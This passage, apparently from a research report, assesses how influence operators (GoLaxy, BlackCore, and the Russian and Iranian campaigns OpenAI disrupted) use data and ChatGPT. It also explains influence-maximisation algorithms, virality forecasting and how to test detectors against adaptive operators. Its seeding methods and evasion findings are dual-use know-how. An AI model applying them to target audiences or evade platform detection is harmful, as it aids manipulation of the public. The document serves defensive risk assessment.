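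Systems designed for China may work less well abroad. A Chinese agency generally cannot have a post removed from a Western platform, and the platform may detect the agency's fake accounts. Foreign audiences are also more varied and speak languages in which the firms have few skilled staff. Language models reduce the language problem, and companies have been adding them to their products. GoLaxy claims that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made its monitoring more effective, but this is again a supplier's description of its own product.

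A leak from another Chinese company shows a more direct interest in people's social ties. Geedge Networks, which Benson and Goldstein also describe as a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells a commercial version of the system that censors China's internet and has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein found in the leaked files a design that combines each person's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. The company's researchers wanted to predict what people they deemed "harmful" might do next, and with whom.

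The prediction work was at an earlier stage than the monitoring. Benson and Goldstein write that the capabilities of such systems remain unclear and that their accuracy may disappoint their designers. In 2024 Geedge's researchers complained of a shortage of computer chips, then shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as points and links. Benson and Goldstein use this shift to argue for stricter American export controls. But it also suggests a limit to those controls, since a developer that cannot run large language models can turn to graph methods instead. A state that has the necessary records may be able to find a dissident's associates with modest computers.

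### BlackCore and the Angolan government

Companies outside China sell influence operations too. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), a research note from a group at the University of Toronto, examines BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells them in several countries. The researchers studied the company's digital infrastructure and identified a training programme for government employees in Angola. The programme included launching an influence operation under BlackCore's supervision, so the company's customers learned to run one themselves.

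In June 2026 Viginum, the French government's watchdog for interference in elections, identified 48 Facebook accounts that showed signs of being fake, some with AI-generated images. They amplified Angolan government material and posts promoting the MPLA, which has ruled the country since 1975. Viginum also found a BlackCore web address that referred to training for the Angolan government. Maka Angola's *Uíge* (2026) reports that Viginum raised a possible link between the accounts and BlackCore but could not identify who had sponsored them. The Citizen Lab's finding, published three months later, fits that link. BlackCore also faces allegations that it ran campaigns in France, apparently around the municipal elections of March 2026.

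This is evidence of use for the supervised operation in Angola. The evidence about analysis is thinner. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian-language news article, *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, that BlackCore sold clients a package of personas, content, artificial amplification and analytics. "Analytics" could mean a study of which accounts matter most, or only a count of views to show the client. Any figures a supplier gave on its own success would in any case be sales material.

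The Angolan case also shows how government officials whose colleagues had learned to run fake accounts could end up deciding which accounts count as fake. Maka Angola accepts that the country needs safeguards against fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns, but warns that a law targeting them could leave the government with the power to decide what is true.

### The operations that OpenAI reported in 2026

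Companies that run language models can see a different part of an operation, namely what its staff type into the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned. Both worked through invented organisations or people that looked independent.

The Russian operation's "research platform" described in the report was a front organisation rather than software for studying audiences. As Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it called itself the Social Research Center and claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and relations between India and the region. Russian operators appear to have controlled it through a fabricated identity. They recruited people in Latin America who interviewed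 experts and wrote reports, apparently not knowing they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research. Antoniuk mentions no tool for analysing networks.

The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. They also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the staff were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that the shortcut "helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

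The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though few of them may have seen the articles. Linvill thinks AI did more than save the operators time, because it produced English convincing enough for real outlets to publish. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do that a few years ago. The operators also posted batches of comments on social media, which drew few likes, views or replies.

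A few months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described operations from China in which accounts used invented personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions, and used it to extract usernames from text and arrange data for spreadsheets. An operator who needs a chatbot for such basic clerical tasks has probably not built an influence ranking, although a list of usernames could be the start of one. Operators also don't need a model to choose a single well-known influencer to encourage.

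### Reach and effect

OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far a campaign's material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. A Chinese campaign that criticised US tariffs and spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data got the lowest rating. OpenAI found that most of the campaign's posts drew little or no visible engagement, and that the claims about stolen data did not spread beyond X. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives ratings for the operations in the October report: 2 for the Iranian comments, 4 for the Iranian articles and 5 for the Russian operation, the highest rating OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted.

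The Russian operation was rated 5 because of a chain of events that started in Peru. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had sent schools a fake email from a regional education authority in Lima. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

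Outsiders can check the later steps of this chain because the news reports and the politician's response are public. The claim that a forged email started it comes from the operators, whom OpenAI caught taking credit for other events they had nothing to do with. Even if they did send the email, the rating records a politician's reaction, not a change in Polish or Peruvian opinion. The scale is useful for comparing how far operations spread, but a high rating does not show that an operation changed public opinion.

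OpenAI makes a similar distinction about the Chinese operations. It considers their attacks on American data centres and on OpenAI itself significant because they show operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, not because they appear to have shifted public opinion. Linvill also discusses how operators produced their material and whether editors accepted it. Neither he nor OpenAI compares the beliefs of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not.

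Over two and a half years, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations. According to Bot Mutiny, the company sees a pattern in which operations that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This could reassure the makers of network detectors, because an influence ranking of social media accounts is little help in persuading an editor to accept an article. The operation that spread furthest used a front organisation and, by its own account, a forged email.

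Fake accounts may also have reached few people because their operators did not know whom to approach. This explanation is more worrying, because an influence ranking would supply that knowledge. OpenAI's cases cannot show whether it is correct, since they include only operators who used ChatGPT and got caught. Nobody has compared fake accounts that had good targeting with those that had none.

### How much of this runs without people

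If software could run a whole campaign, an operator could feed a detector's scores directly into it and act on thousands of them a day. Chinese companies are working toward such software. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce and distribute comments, reposts and likes by themselves. Another firm, Anting, works with the Harbin Institute of Technology on autonomous systems for intervening in social media, including X.

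As of April 2026, however, Ohlberg judged that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing. Most products in use relied on human operators who worked with digital management tools. She points to a commenting system from Beijing Wisdom Star, whose three main features are monitoring human staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

The October cases fit this description. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's judgement that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Russian operation needed employees to conduct interviews, and the Iranian one needed editors to accept its pitches. But these are only two operations, and OpenAI would have no record of a campaign that ran entirely on an operator's own models. A sensible threat assessment would treat autonomous operation as a capability that companies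 are building, and would review the evidence often because the underlying models improve quickly.

### Whether operators reuse academic detectors

The next table separates evidence that these operators deceived people from evidence that they analysed accounts, audiences or networks. The second kind is the relevant one for someone deciding what to do with a detector.

| Case | Fake accounts, front organisations or organised comments | Analysis of accounts, audiences or networks |
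|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Built, with some evidence of use in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Profiles built; network mapping claimed |
| Chinese opinion-monitoring firms | Used, mainly inside China | Monitoring of posts and topics used |
| Geedge | None reported | Profiles of citizens built; prediction still in research |
| BlackCore | Used in Angola | Analytics claimed |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Used | None reported |
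| Iranian fake journalists | Used | None reported |
| Chinese campaign on tariffs and ChatGPT data | Used | None reported |

None of these is a documented case of an operator reusing a published academic detector. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Platforms see what accounts do and OpenAI sees what people ask its models, but neither would see an operator download a detector and run it on a private computer. Proof would probably have to come from a leak or a former employee. The GoLaxy files are such a leak, but they have so far revealed only the company's own products and those of its partners, including one that GoLaxy lists for creating virtual personas.

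GoLaxy already monitored opinion when it moved into manipulation with help from its own researchers. This should not count as a case of reuse, because no outsider repurposed a publicly available protective tool. The two routes call for different precautions. Withholding a model's code can hinder an operator who wants to download it, but it has no effect on a company whose own staff know how to build one.

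Research institutions are closely involved in this second route. The Institute of Computing Technology has an extensive network of companies that turn its research into products, and several of them monitor and manage public opinion. Researchers at the Academy's Institute of Automation hold shares in another such company, Zhongke Wenge, whose chairman said the arrangement was meant to encourage scientists to be entrepreneurial. Eefung, a firm in Hunan, runs a joint data-processing centre with the National University of Defense Technology. Ohlberg concludes that Western universities should consider these ties before entering partnerships in China, because a partner could repurpose the research products or the researchers' expertise. A team with a network detector would therefore need to check who else employs or funds its collaborators, and which companies have the right to commercialise their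 joint work.

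## Estimating how much influence rankings and spread forecasts would add

There is no documented case of an operator using a published influence ranking. Instead of judging the risk from past campaigns, a team that has built a ranking can estimate how much further a message would travel with it than without it. To do that, the team needs to know how algorithms choose accounts and how well anyone can predict spread.

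### Influence maximisation

The mathematics comes from marketing, where a company can give free samples to a few people in the hope that their recommendations will reach many others. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) formalised the choice of those people as influence maximisation, the problem of finding the $k$ members of a network who would together reach the most people, for a given number $k$.

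The expected reach of a set of accounts depends on how messages spread. The independent cascade model, one of two basic models of spread, starts with the chosen accounts "active" (they have shared the message). Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour, with a fixed probability of success for each link. Neighbours it activates get their own chances in the next step, and the process ends when a step produces no new active accounts. The expected reach of a starting set $S$, written $\sigma(S)$, is the average number of active accounts at the end, including the starting ones.

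There are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 accounts from 10,000, which is too many to check one by one. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They used a greedy method that picks the account with the largest expected reach, then repeatedly adds whichever account would most increase the set's total expected reach.

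This works well because reach has diminishing returns. An account adds at least as much to a small set $S$ as to any larger set $T$ that contains it:

$$\sigma(S \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(S) \;\ge\; \sigma(T \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(T)$$

We can see why by flipping the coin for every link in advance and marking the successful links as open. Each starting account then reaches a fixed group, everyone connected to it by a path of open links. Several starting accounts together reach everyone in any of their groups. A new account adds only the people the others miss, and a larger starting set misses fewer people. This holds for every result of the coin flips, so it also holds for the average.

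The greedy method's guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best possible set of $k$ accounts has an expected reach of 1,000 and the current selection reaches 400, leaving a gap of 600. Adding all $k$ of the best accounts would close that gap, so with diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of it on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well as that account. After $k$ choices, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the optimum, which is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible reach. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the general theorem, and Kempe and colleagues later showed that it applies to influence. Estimating reach by simulation weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks* (Khanna and Lucier, 2014) notes that guaranteeing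 a better fraction is NP-hard for networks whose links have a direction, as follows do.

The 63% figure compares the greedy method with a perfect one. Assessing misuse requires comparing the greedy method with what an operator could do by sorting accounts by follower count.

### Placing a correction

The same method can help a health agency decide who should share a correction. Suppose the agency can ask two accounts, and each link passes the correction on with probability 0.5. Account A links to C and D, and account B links to D, E and F. Asking A alone would reach an expected 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 accounts, and asking B alone would reach 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. The greedy method therefore starts with B.

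If both share the correction, D has two chances to receive it and misses it only if both fail, so the probability that D receives it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The expected reach of both is

$$\underbrace{2}_{A,\,B} + \underbrace{0.5}_{C} + \underbrace{0.75}_{D} + \underbrace{0.5}_{E} + \underbrace{0.5}_{F} = 4.25.$$

Once the agency has chosen B, adding A increases the expected reach by 1.75, although A's expected reach by itself is 2. The difference of 0.25 is the probability that A and B would both have got the correction to D.

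If we add an account G with links to E and F, it has as many links as A, so a list sorted by follower count would rank the two equally. But both of G's links overlap with B's, so G would add only 1.5, for a total of 4. The greedy method's main advantage over a simple count is avoiding this overlap. Here it picks A, which makes the total 0.25, or about 6%, higher than picking G would.

This calculation does not depend on whether the message is true, so every number would stay the same if the rumour replaced the correction.

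In *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011) modelled a correction competing with a false message that is already spreading. They aimed to choose the starting accounts for the correction that would leave the fewest people believing the false message, rather than simply reach the most people. They proved that the greedy guarantee also holds for several versions of this problem.

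This changes whom the agency should ask in the example. Suppose the rumour is heading for D, E and F, and that anyone who receives the correction first is safe from it. Asking B protects 1.5 of these three people on average. Asking A as well raises this to 1.75, so A now adds only 0.25, because the rumour isn't heading for C. Asking G instead of A would add 0.5. The agency therefore needs to know where the rumour is going as well as who follows whom, while an operator who wants only reach needs to know only who follows whom. Corsi and colleagues describe a similar imbalance across AI applications, where attacking a weak point usually takes less coordination and planning than a comprehensive defence.

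Researchers are still developing ways to limit misinformation. Tong, Wu and Du, in *On Misinformation Containment in Online Social Networks*, analyse the problem with any number of competing messages, and *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling* (2026) addresses how to minimise spread. But Budak and colleagues also found that rules that need little computation, such as choosing the accounts with the most links, usually came close to the greedy method. If that is true of corrections, it may well be true of rumours, and a sophisticated ranking would then add little for people spreading rumours or people countering them.

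### Unknown probabilities and missing links

Kempe and colleagues found a larger advantage when they tested the greedy method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In a model where people adopt an idea once enough of their contacts have, the method reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else.

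The independent cascade model's results varied greatly with the probability assigned to each link. At 1%, each chosen physicist activated only about three others on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen physicist activated almost a quarter of the network, and the rest added little. Choosing physicists at random even worked better than choosing those with the most links once the set exceeded 12, because the best-connected physicists mostly reached the same colleagues. Kempe and colleagues set these probabilities themselves and explicitly left aside the problem of estimating them from data, which anyone planning a real correction or campaign would have to face.

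The probability that a post spreads across a link may not be fixed. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied simulated users run by language models, who saw how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post before deciding whether to share it. No single response curve described their decisions. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate, and the errors grew when some users had far more contacts than others. Predictions matched the full simulations when they used responses measured in the right social context. People may respond differently from language models, but the result is a reason for caution when testing a ranking on artificial users.

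The recorded network may also miss much of what influences people. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) compared models of social influence with a baseline in which opinions wander at random. In one of its three social media datasets, the best model barely improved on the baseline, which suggests that the visible links carried little information about who influenced whom. In another, from the Russian network VKontakte, modelling influence between contacts added almost nothing, although other features of the model helped considerably. Modelling whose opinions people attended to helped substantially only in the third dataset. A ranking built from visible links alone could therefore identify the wrong people even if it looked precise.

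Platforms also decide what users see. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) fitted growth curves to X posts collected from November 2025 to January 2026. It warns that the fitted values hold only for that period, because any change to X's recommendation algorithm may alter how posts grow. The study used 348 posts for training and 86 for testing, mostly about technology. Its model predicts only the shape of a post's growth, so it cannot identify which posts will become popular.

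### Forecasts before and after a post appears

An operator choosing what to post needs a forecast before anything has spread, while a fact-checker choosing what to investigate can wait half an hour. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, argue that researchers too often confuse these two tasks. Forecasts that use early spread are much more accurate, but mainly because posts that are already successful tend to become more so, and they don't help anyone work out how to create a successful post.

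The usual measure of such forecasts is $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\text{forecast}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\text{average} - \text{actual}_i)^2}$$

A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an $R^2$ of 0. Scores in between can make a model seem more accurate than it is. At an $R^2$ of 0.5, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is still about 71% as large as it would be if the model always predicted the average.

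Martin and colleagues forecast how many times users would reshare Twitter posts, using only information available beforehand. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, even though it had data on how identical content had performed in the past, which people outside a platform rarely have. In their simulations of spread on an artificial network, forecasts could be much better, but only if all items were equally appealing and the forecaster knew the whole system perfectly in advance. Slight differences in appeal, or small errors in judging it, considerably reduced the best possible accuracy. They concluded that real forecasts probably couldn't be much more accurate than theirs.

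An earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues helps explain how a ranking can still be useful. Its model explained only about a third of the variation in how widely individual posts spread, but its forecasts were almost exactly right on average for groups of posts with similar predictions. The forecast for a single post is therefore unreliable, but an operator who posts thousands of times could benefit from the accurate average. The account's past success was by far the most informative feature, and details of the content added very little, so anyone who can see past reshare counts already has much of this information.

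Recent forecasts made after early spread have also had modest results. Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, predicted how much each sharing tree would grow after its first 30 minutes, to help human reviewers decide which claims to check. They tested 352 trees about 59 claims that were not in the training data. A forecast based only on the number of accounts in the tree after 30 minutes had an $R^2$ of 0.307. Adding measures of the tree's shape and timing raised it to 0.323. Compared with always predicting the average, the first forecast reduced typical error by about 17% and the second by about 18%.

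The extra measures seemed to help more on the 97 trees that were most active early on, which matter most to both fact-checkers and operators. $R^2$ rose from 0.248 to 0.395 on these trees, but the 95% interval for the reduction in average error ran from −1.9% to 23.9%, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. Knowing which claims will grow also doesn't help much in finding the false ones. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues used patterns in the first 15 replies to tell true claims from false ones, and the score ranked a random pair of one true and one false claim correctly only 53.8% of the time.

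*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, which tested models on Bluesky and three Reddit communities, shows the value of early spread data most clearly. For the community on future technology, forecasts of how many users would join a discussion were typically off by a factor of about 3.9 when the model had only the opening post and its context, and by a factor of about 1.9 after three hours of replies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later test leaves out discussions that had already ended. Errors generally grew as forecasts extended further ahead.

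The same benchmark gives a rough idea of what graph methods add. In forecasting the size of a Bluesky discussion's widest level from the opening post alone, the graph model had a squared error only 1% lower than that of a simple model that ignores how replies connect. After 20 minutes, its error was 27% lower. On Reddit, the advantage before any replies was larger, at 6% to 13%. Language models did worse than the graph model in every Bluesky test. The graph model was also tested on identifying posts that would end up in the top quarter by likes. After some early replies, it ranked a random top-quarter post above a random other post about 83% of the time, averaged over the datasets. That could be useful for sorting a queue, but reaching the top quarter falls far short of going viral.

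Even these figures may be too optimistic if the models were trained on events that happened after the ones they had to predict. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, found that most earlier work allows this by splitting its examples at random. On a dataset of scientific citations, random splitting inflated one model's score by up to 151% compared with a test in which all training data came before the test data. The best-performing model also changed. They found strong changes over time in Twitter and Weibo data as well, which makes an old forecast model unreliable for a new campaign.

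### A simulation of manipulated feeds

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examines how manipulation affects a whole network, rather than predicting one post. It uses a simulation, partly because experiments on real communities could harm them. The researchers took 10,006 Twitter accounts and about 1.8 million follower links from data collected in June 2017, then added simulated fake accounts. The real accounts all shared news regularly and had shared at least one link to a low-quality source.

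Each simulated user has a short feed of recent messages and either posts something new or reshares a message from the feed. Users are more likely to reshare appealing, recent and popular messages. Every message has a quality score, and the fake accounts post only messages of the lowest quality. The outcome is the average quality of messages in genuine users' feeds, compared with a run without fake accounts.

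The most damaging single tactic cut average quality to less than half its normal level, and the most damaging combination cut it to 30%. The harm came mostly from genuine users following fake accounts, so Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms put more effort into finding and removing the fake ones.

More surprisingly, the fake accounts did less harm to the network as a whole when they drew their followers mainly from influential users than when they drew the same number at random. Low-quality messages filled the influential users' feeds and competed for their limited attention, so most other users saw fewer of them. Targeting people who often shared misinformation, or people on one political side, also reduced the total harm.

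This seems to contradict Kempe and colleagues, whose greedy method easily beat random choice in most of their tests. But their model has one message and no competition for attention, and they chose at most 30 starting points, while the simulated fake accounts had far wider access. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reports an earlier version of the simulation, in which focusing on well-followed users was slightly more harmful than random choice when few people followed the fake accounts, and less harmful when many did. A ranking would matter most to operators with limited resources, and Truong and colleagues say that these operators need further study.

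The simulation is only partly reassuring. It weighted users by follower count and did not test a ranking that avoids overlap, such as the one the greedy method produces. An operator may also care about one community rather than the whole network, and the targeted groups did see worse content. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users all behave alike and that the model omits search and the details of real recommendation algorithms. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a list of influential accounts makes a campaign more harmful.

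### Measuring marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. For an influence ranking, a team can measure one part of it: the extra reach in simulation. If $R_{\text{release}}$ is the reach with the team's output and $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best reach with freely available information, the relative gain is

$$\frac{R_{\text{release}} - R_{\text{free}}}{R_{\text{free}}}.$$

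Suppose the university team with the health detector uses eleven months of data to select ten accounts by several methods. It then simulates how far a message from each set would spread on the network of the twelfth month. The results might look like this:

| How the team selects ten accounts | Average simulated reach |
|---|---|
| At random | 400 |
| By follower count | 1,000 |
| With public influence-maximisation software | 1,100 |
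| With the team's ranking | 1,150 |

The ranking nearly triples the reach compared with random choice, but that comparison exaggerates the risk because nobody planning a campaign has to choose at random. An operator with the network data and some programming skill could already reach 1,100 people, so the ranking adds 50 people, or 4.5%. An amateur who can see only follower counts would gain 150 people, or 15%, if the team published the finished list. If it published only the code, the amateur would still lack the data and might gain nothing. The team should therefore calculate the gain separately for each kind of operator and each form of release in its threat assessment.

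Public software has long been available and belongs in the comparison. Leaving it out would count things operators can already do as effects of the team's release. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks*, described the original greedy method as slow and offered an alternative for large networks. Faster algorithms continue to appear, such as the one in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (2026). For a spread forecast, the obvious free substitute is the number of early shares, which accounted for most of the accuracy that Gupta and colleagues achieved.

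If the public software is based on the independent cascade model and the test simulates spread with the same model and probabilities, the software will look better than it would on a real platform, and the test will understate how much the team's ranking adds. The team should repeat the test with several spread models, a range of probabilities, and different months or networks. If the gain is 50 on average but ranges from −40 to 140, the test is too imprecise to rule out a gain of more than 10%.

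Historical networks are real, but they record only what people did. If a popular doctor never shared a rumour, the data contain no direct evidence of how far it would have spread from her account, so the simulation can only estimate this from other messages. The accounts also belong to real people, so a test that selects the best ones for spreading a health rumour produces a sensitive list even if nobody intends to use it. The team can delete the list and keep only the totals.

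Synthetic networks avoid that problem. *TeleTwin* can measure how often simulated ordinary channels forward campaign posts, and how often they publish original posts that repeat a campaign's message, which a count of forwards would miss. It also includes a condition in which no ordinary channel follows the campaign, as a baseline for how many similar posts would have appeared anyway. But a synthetic network's results are only as reliable as its assumptions about when people share, and the experiments with language-model agents show how easily those assumptions can be wrong.

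The estimate also depends on what a team counts. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, roughly ten times as many accounts saw a message as reshared it, and the two numbers grew at different rates, so a team that counts only reshares could underestimate exposure. Counting all views could overestimate how many different people a campaign reached, because some people see it repeatedly. According to *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter.

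Most reach tests also assume that the platform does not respond to the campaign. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that simulated operators trained to seek engagement became easier to catch, so a campaign's gain in reach could be short-lived.

A release can also reduce the time, money and skill an operator needs, which the reach test doesn't measure. If the ranking achieves the same reach as the public software but saves an operator three months of collecting and cleaning data, the test will show a gain of zero. The team should therefore record the time, money and skill that each method requires alongside its reach. It can also use the same simulations to measure the benefit for a health agency, by counting how many people a correction protects with and without the ranking. A 4.5% gain for operators would be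 a stronger reason for concern if the agency gained 1% than if it gained 30%.

### Reach and persuasion

No version of the reach test measures whether people would believe the message. "Active" in the independent cascade model can mean that someone shared a post, and people also share posts to mock or correct them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* reports that field experiments still find modest changes in attitudes, if any. If one in a hundred people who saw the rumour changed their mind, the 50 extra people in the example would mean one more changed mind for every two messages, on average. The true rate could be much lower or, for a frightening rumour during an epidemic, higher.

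Researchers who model protective measures face the same gap. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated what would happen if Twitter users watched short videos about common manipulation techniques. To use evidence from a large field experiment on YouTube, the researchers had to assume that the effect would carry over to Twitter and last for a month, and that people who became less susceptible to misinformation would share proportionally less of it. The simulation predicted a modest fall of 1.6 retweets per user, but this largely followed from the researchers' decision to model the videos as lowering the probability of retweeting unreliable sources.

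Some harms would remain even if few people were persuaded. A ministry that uses the ranking to find prominent critics does not need to persuade anybody, and neither does someone who uses it to choose doctors to harass. For those entries in the team's assessment, the relevant comparison is how many of the ranked people someone could have identified without the ranking.

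## Testing and training a detector against operators who adapt

Most accuracy tests do not account for operators who respond to the detector. Researchers train a detector on campaigns that a platform has already removed, then test it on other accounts from the same campaigns. The behaviour of those accounts is fixed, so the test does not measure how well the detector works against an operator who changes behaviour after losing accounts. Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that manipulation can mislead detectors that rely on comments and sharing patterns.

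A more realistic test has four steps. The team keeps whole campaigns, operators and time periods out of the training data. It fixes the false-positive rate, then tests the detector against an adaptive opponent, a real or simulated operator who changes behaviour in response to the detector. It tests again after any retraining. The easier steps come first because if the detector fails on an ordinary campaign from a new operator, the team doesn't need to build an adaptive opponent to find that weakness.

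### Holding out campaigns, operators and periods

Many studies split their accounts at random into a training set and a test set. Accounts in one campaign tend to share topics, links and habits, so a detector tested this way has already learned much about the campaign it is supposed to discover. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that random splits can substantially overestimate real-world performance. They want detectors tested on later periods than those they were trained on, and on communities absent from the training data.

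In *IOHunter*, Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same detector. IOHunter is a graph neural network that combines the text of an account's posts with a coordination network, which joins two accounts if they resemble each other on any of five measures, such as sharing the same links or hashtags. The data came from state-backed operations on Twitter in six countries. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for operator accounts and the F1 for genuine ones.

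With a random split inside each country, IOHunter averaged 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the leading earlier method. Minici and colleagues then trained it on five countries and tested it on the sixth. The average across the six tests was 0.79. Scores ranged from 0.91 for Venezuela to 0.58 for China, where the random split had given 0.93. Someone who saw only the random splits would have expected IOHunter to work almost equally well everywhere.

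When the researchers added 0.1% of the new country's labeled training accounts, about a dozen for Cuba, the average score rose to 0.83. A platform that has identified a handful of accounts in a new campaign could therefore improve its detector quickly, though the score for China still reached only 0.65.

A detector's performance also depends on how recent its training data is. Tian and Rizoiu tested a conventionally trained detector on Twitter campaigns from 2021. It scored 0.74 when its training data ran through 2020 and 0.55 when the data stopped at the end of 2019. This gives the university team with the health detector a reason to test on the latest months and to leave a gap between the training data and those months, since a detector in use will often be a year out of date.

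The labels also limit what any such test can establish. In *MoltGraph*, the labels for coordinated agents come partly from the platform's spam marks, and Mukherjee and colleagues caution that agents without a label are not verified as harmless. If a detector flags an operator that the platform missed, the test counts the correct detection as a false positive.

### Fixing the false-positive rate

Lowering a detector's threshold for flagging accounts catches more operator accounts but also flags more genuine ones, so two detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate. The team should set each detector's threshold using genuine accounts kept out of both training and the final test, then report the share of operator accounts that each detector finds.

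The acceptable false-positive rate should depend on how many flags people can check. If a platform has a million accounts and its analysts can review 1,000 of them a month, a monthly scan needs a rate below 0.1%. If a detector wrongly flags none of $n$ genuine accounts in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The team would therefore need to test about 3,000 genuine accounts without a wrong flag to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

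An average rate can also hide large differences between communities. *TeleTwin* planted artificial campaigns in real Telegram data and set each detector's threshold so that it found 80% of the campaign's channels. For one of the hardest campaigns, a detector that compares the meaning of posts also flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compares wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. With so few channels, that rate is very rough, but replacing one detector with the other would still have shifted false flags from one side of a conflict to another.

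### Building the opponent

Real operators rarely reveal which accounts they run, so a test needs artificial campaigns whose members the researchers know. They can then count what the detector misses, which is impossible with undiscovered campaigns. Grimme did the same, placing AI-written messages in real data streams and checking that his method recovered them. The *TeleTwin* campaigns concerned invented organisations and vague rumours, and the researchers never posted them on any platform. Other teams should take both precautions.

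The posts surrounding a test campaign should be real. *TeleTwin* ran a campaign inside a simulated Telegram, using a detector that had perfectly identified a similar campaign in real data. In the simulation, the detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random genuine one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One language model had written for all the simulated channels, and by the detector's measure they resembled each other about 40 times as much as real channels do. This made the whole simulated platform look like a coordinated campaign, so a team that tested only there might have rejected a good detector.

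To simulate an adaptive opponent, a planted campaign needs some feedback from the detector and must change its plan in response. How much feedback to give depends on the levels of access in the team's threat assessment. In the experiments by Tian and Rizoiu, the simulated operators could tell whether the detector was still watching an account but could not see its scores, much like a real operator who notices suspensions. These experiments are a poor guide to what someone could do with unlimited queries or a copy of the model, so a team that plans to offer either should run a harder test.

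### Training against simulated operators

Tian and Rizoiu published the most detailed study of this kind in November 2026. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive of state-backed operations, released between October 2018 and February 2021, with 12 for training and 8 for testing. The genuine comparison accounts matched the campaigns in topic and level of activity.

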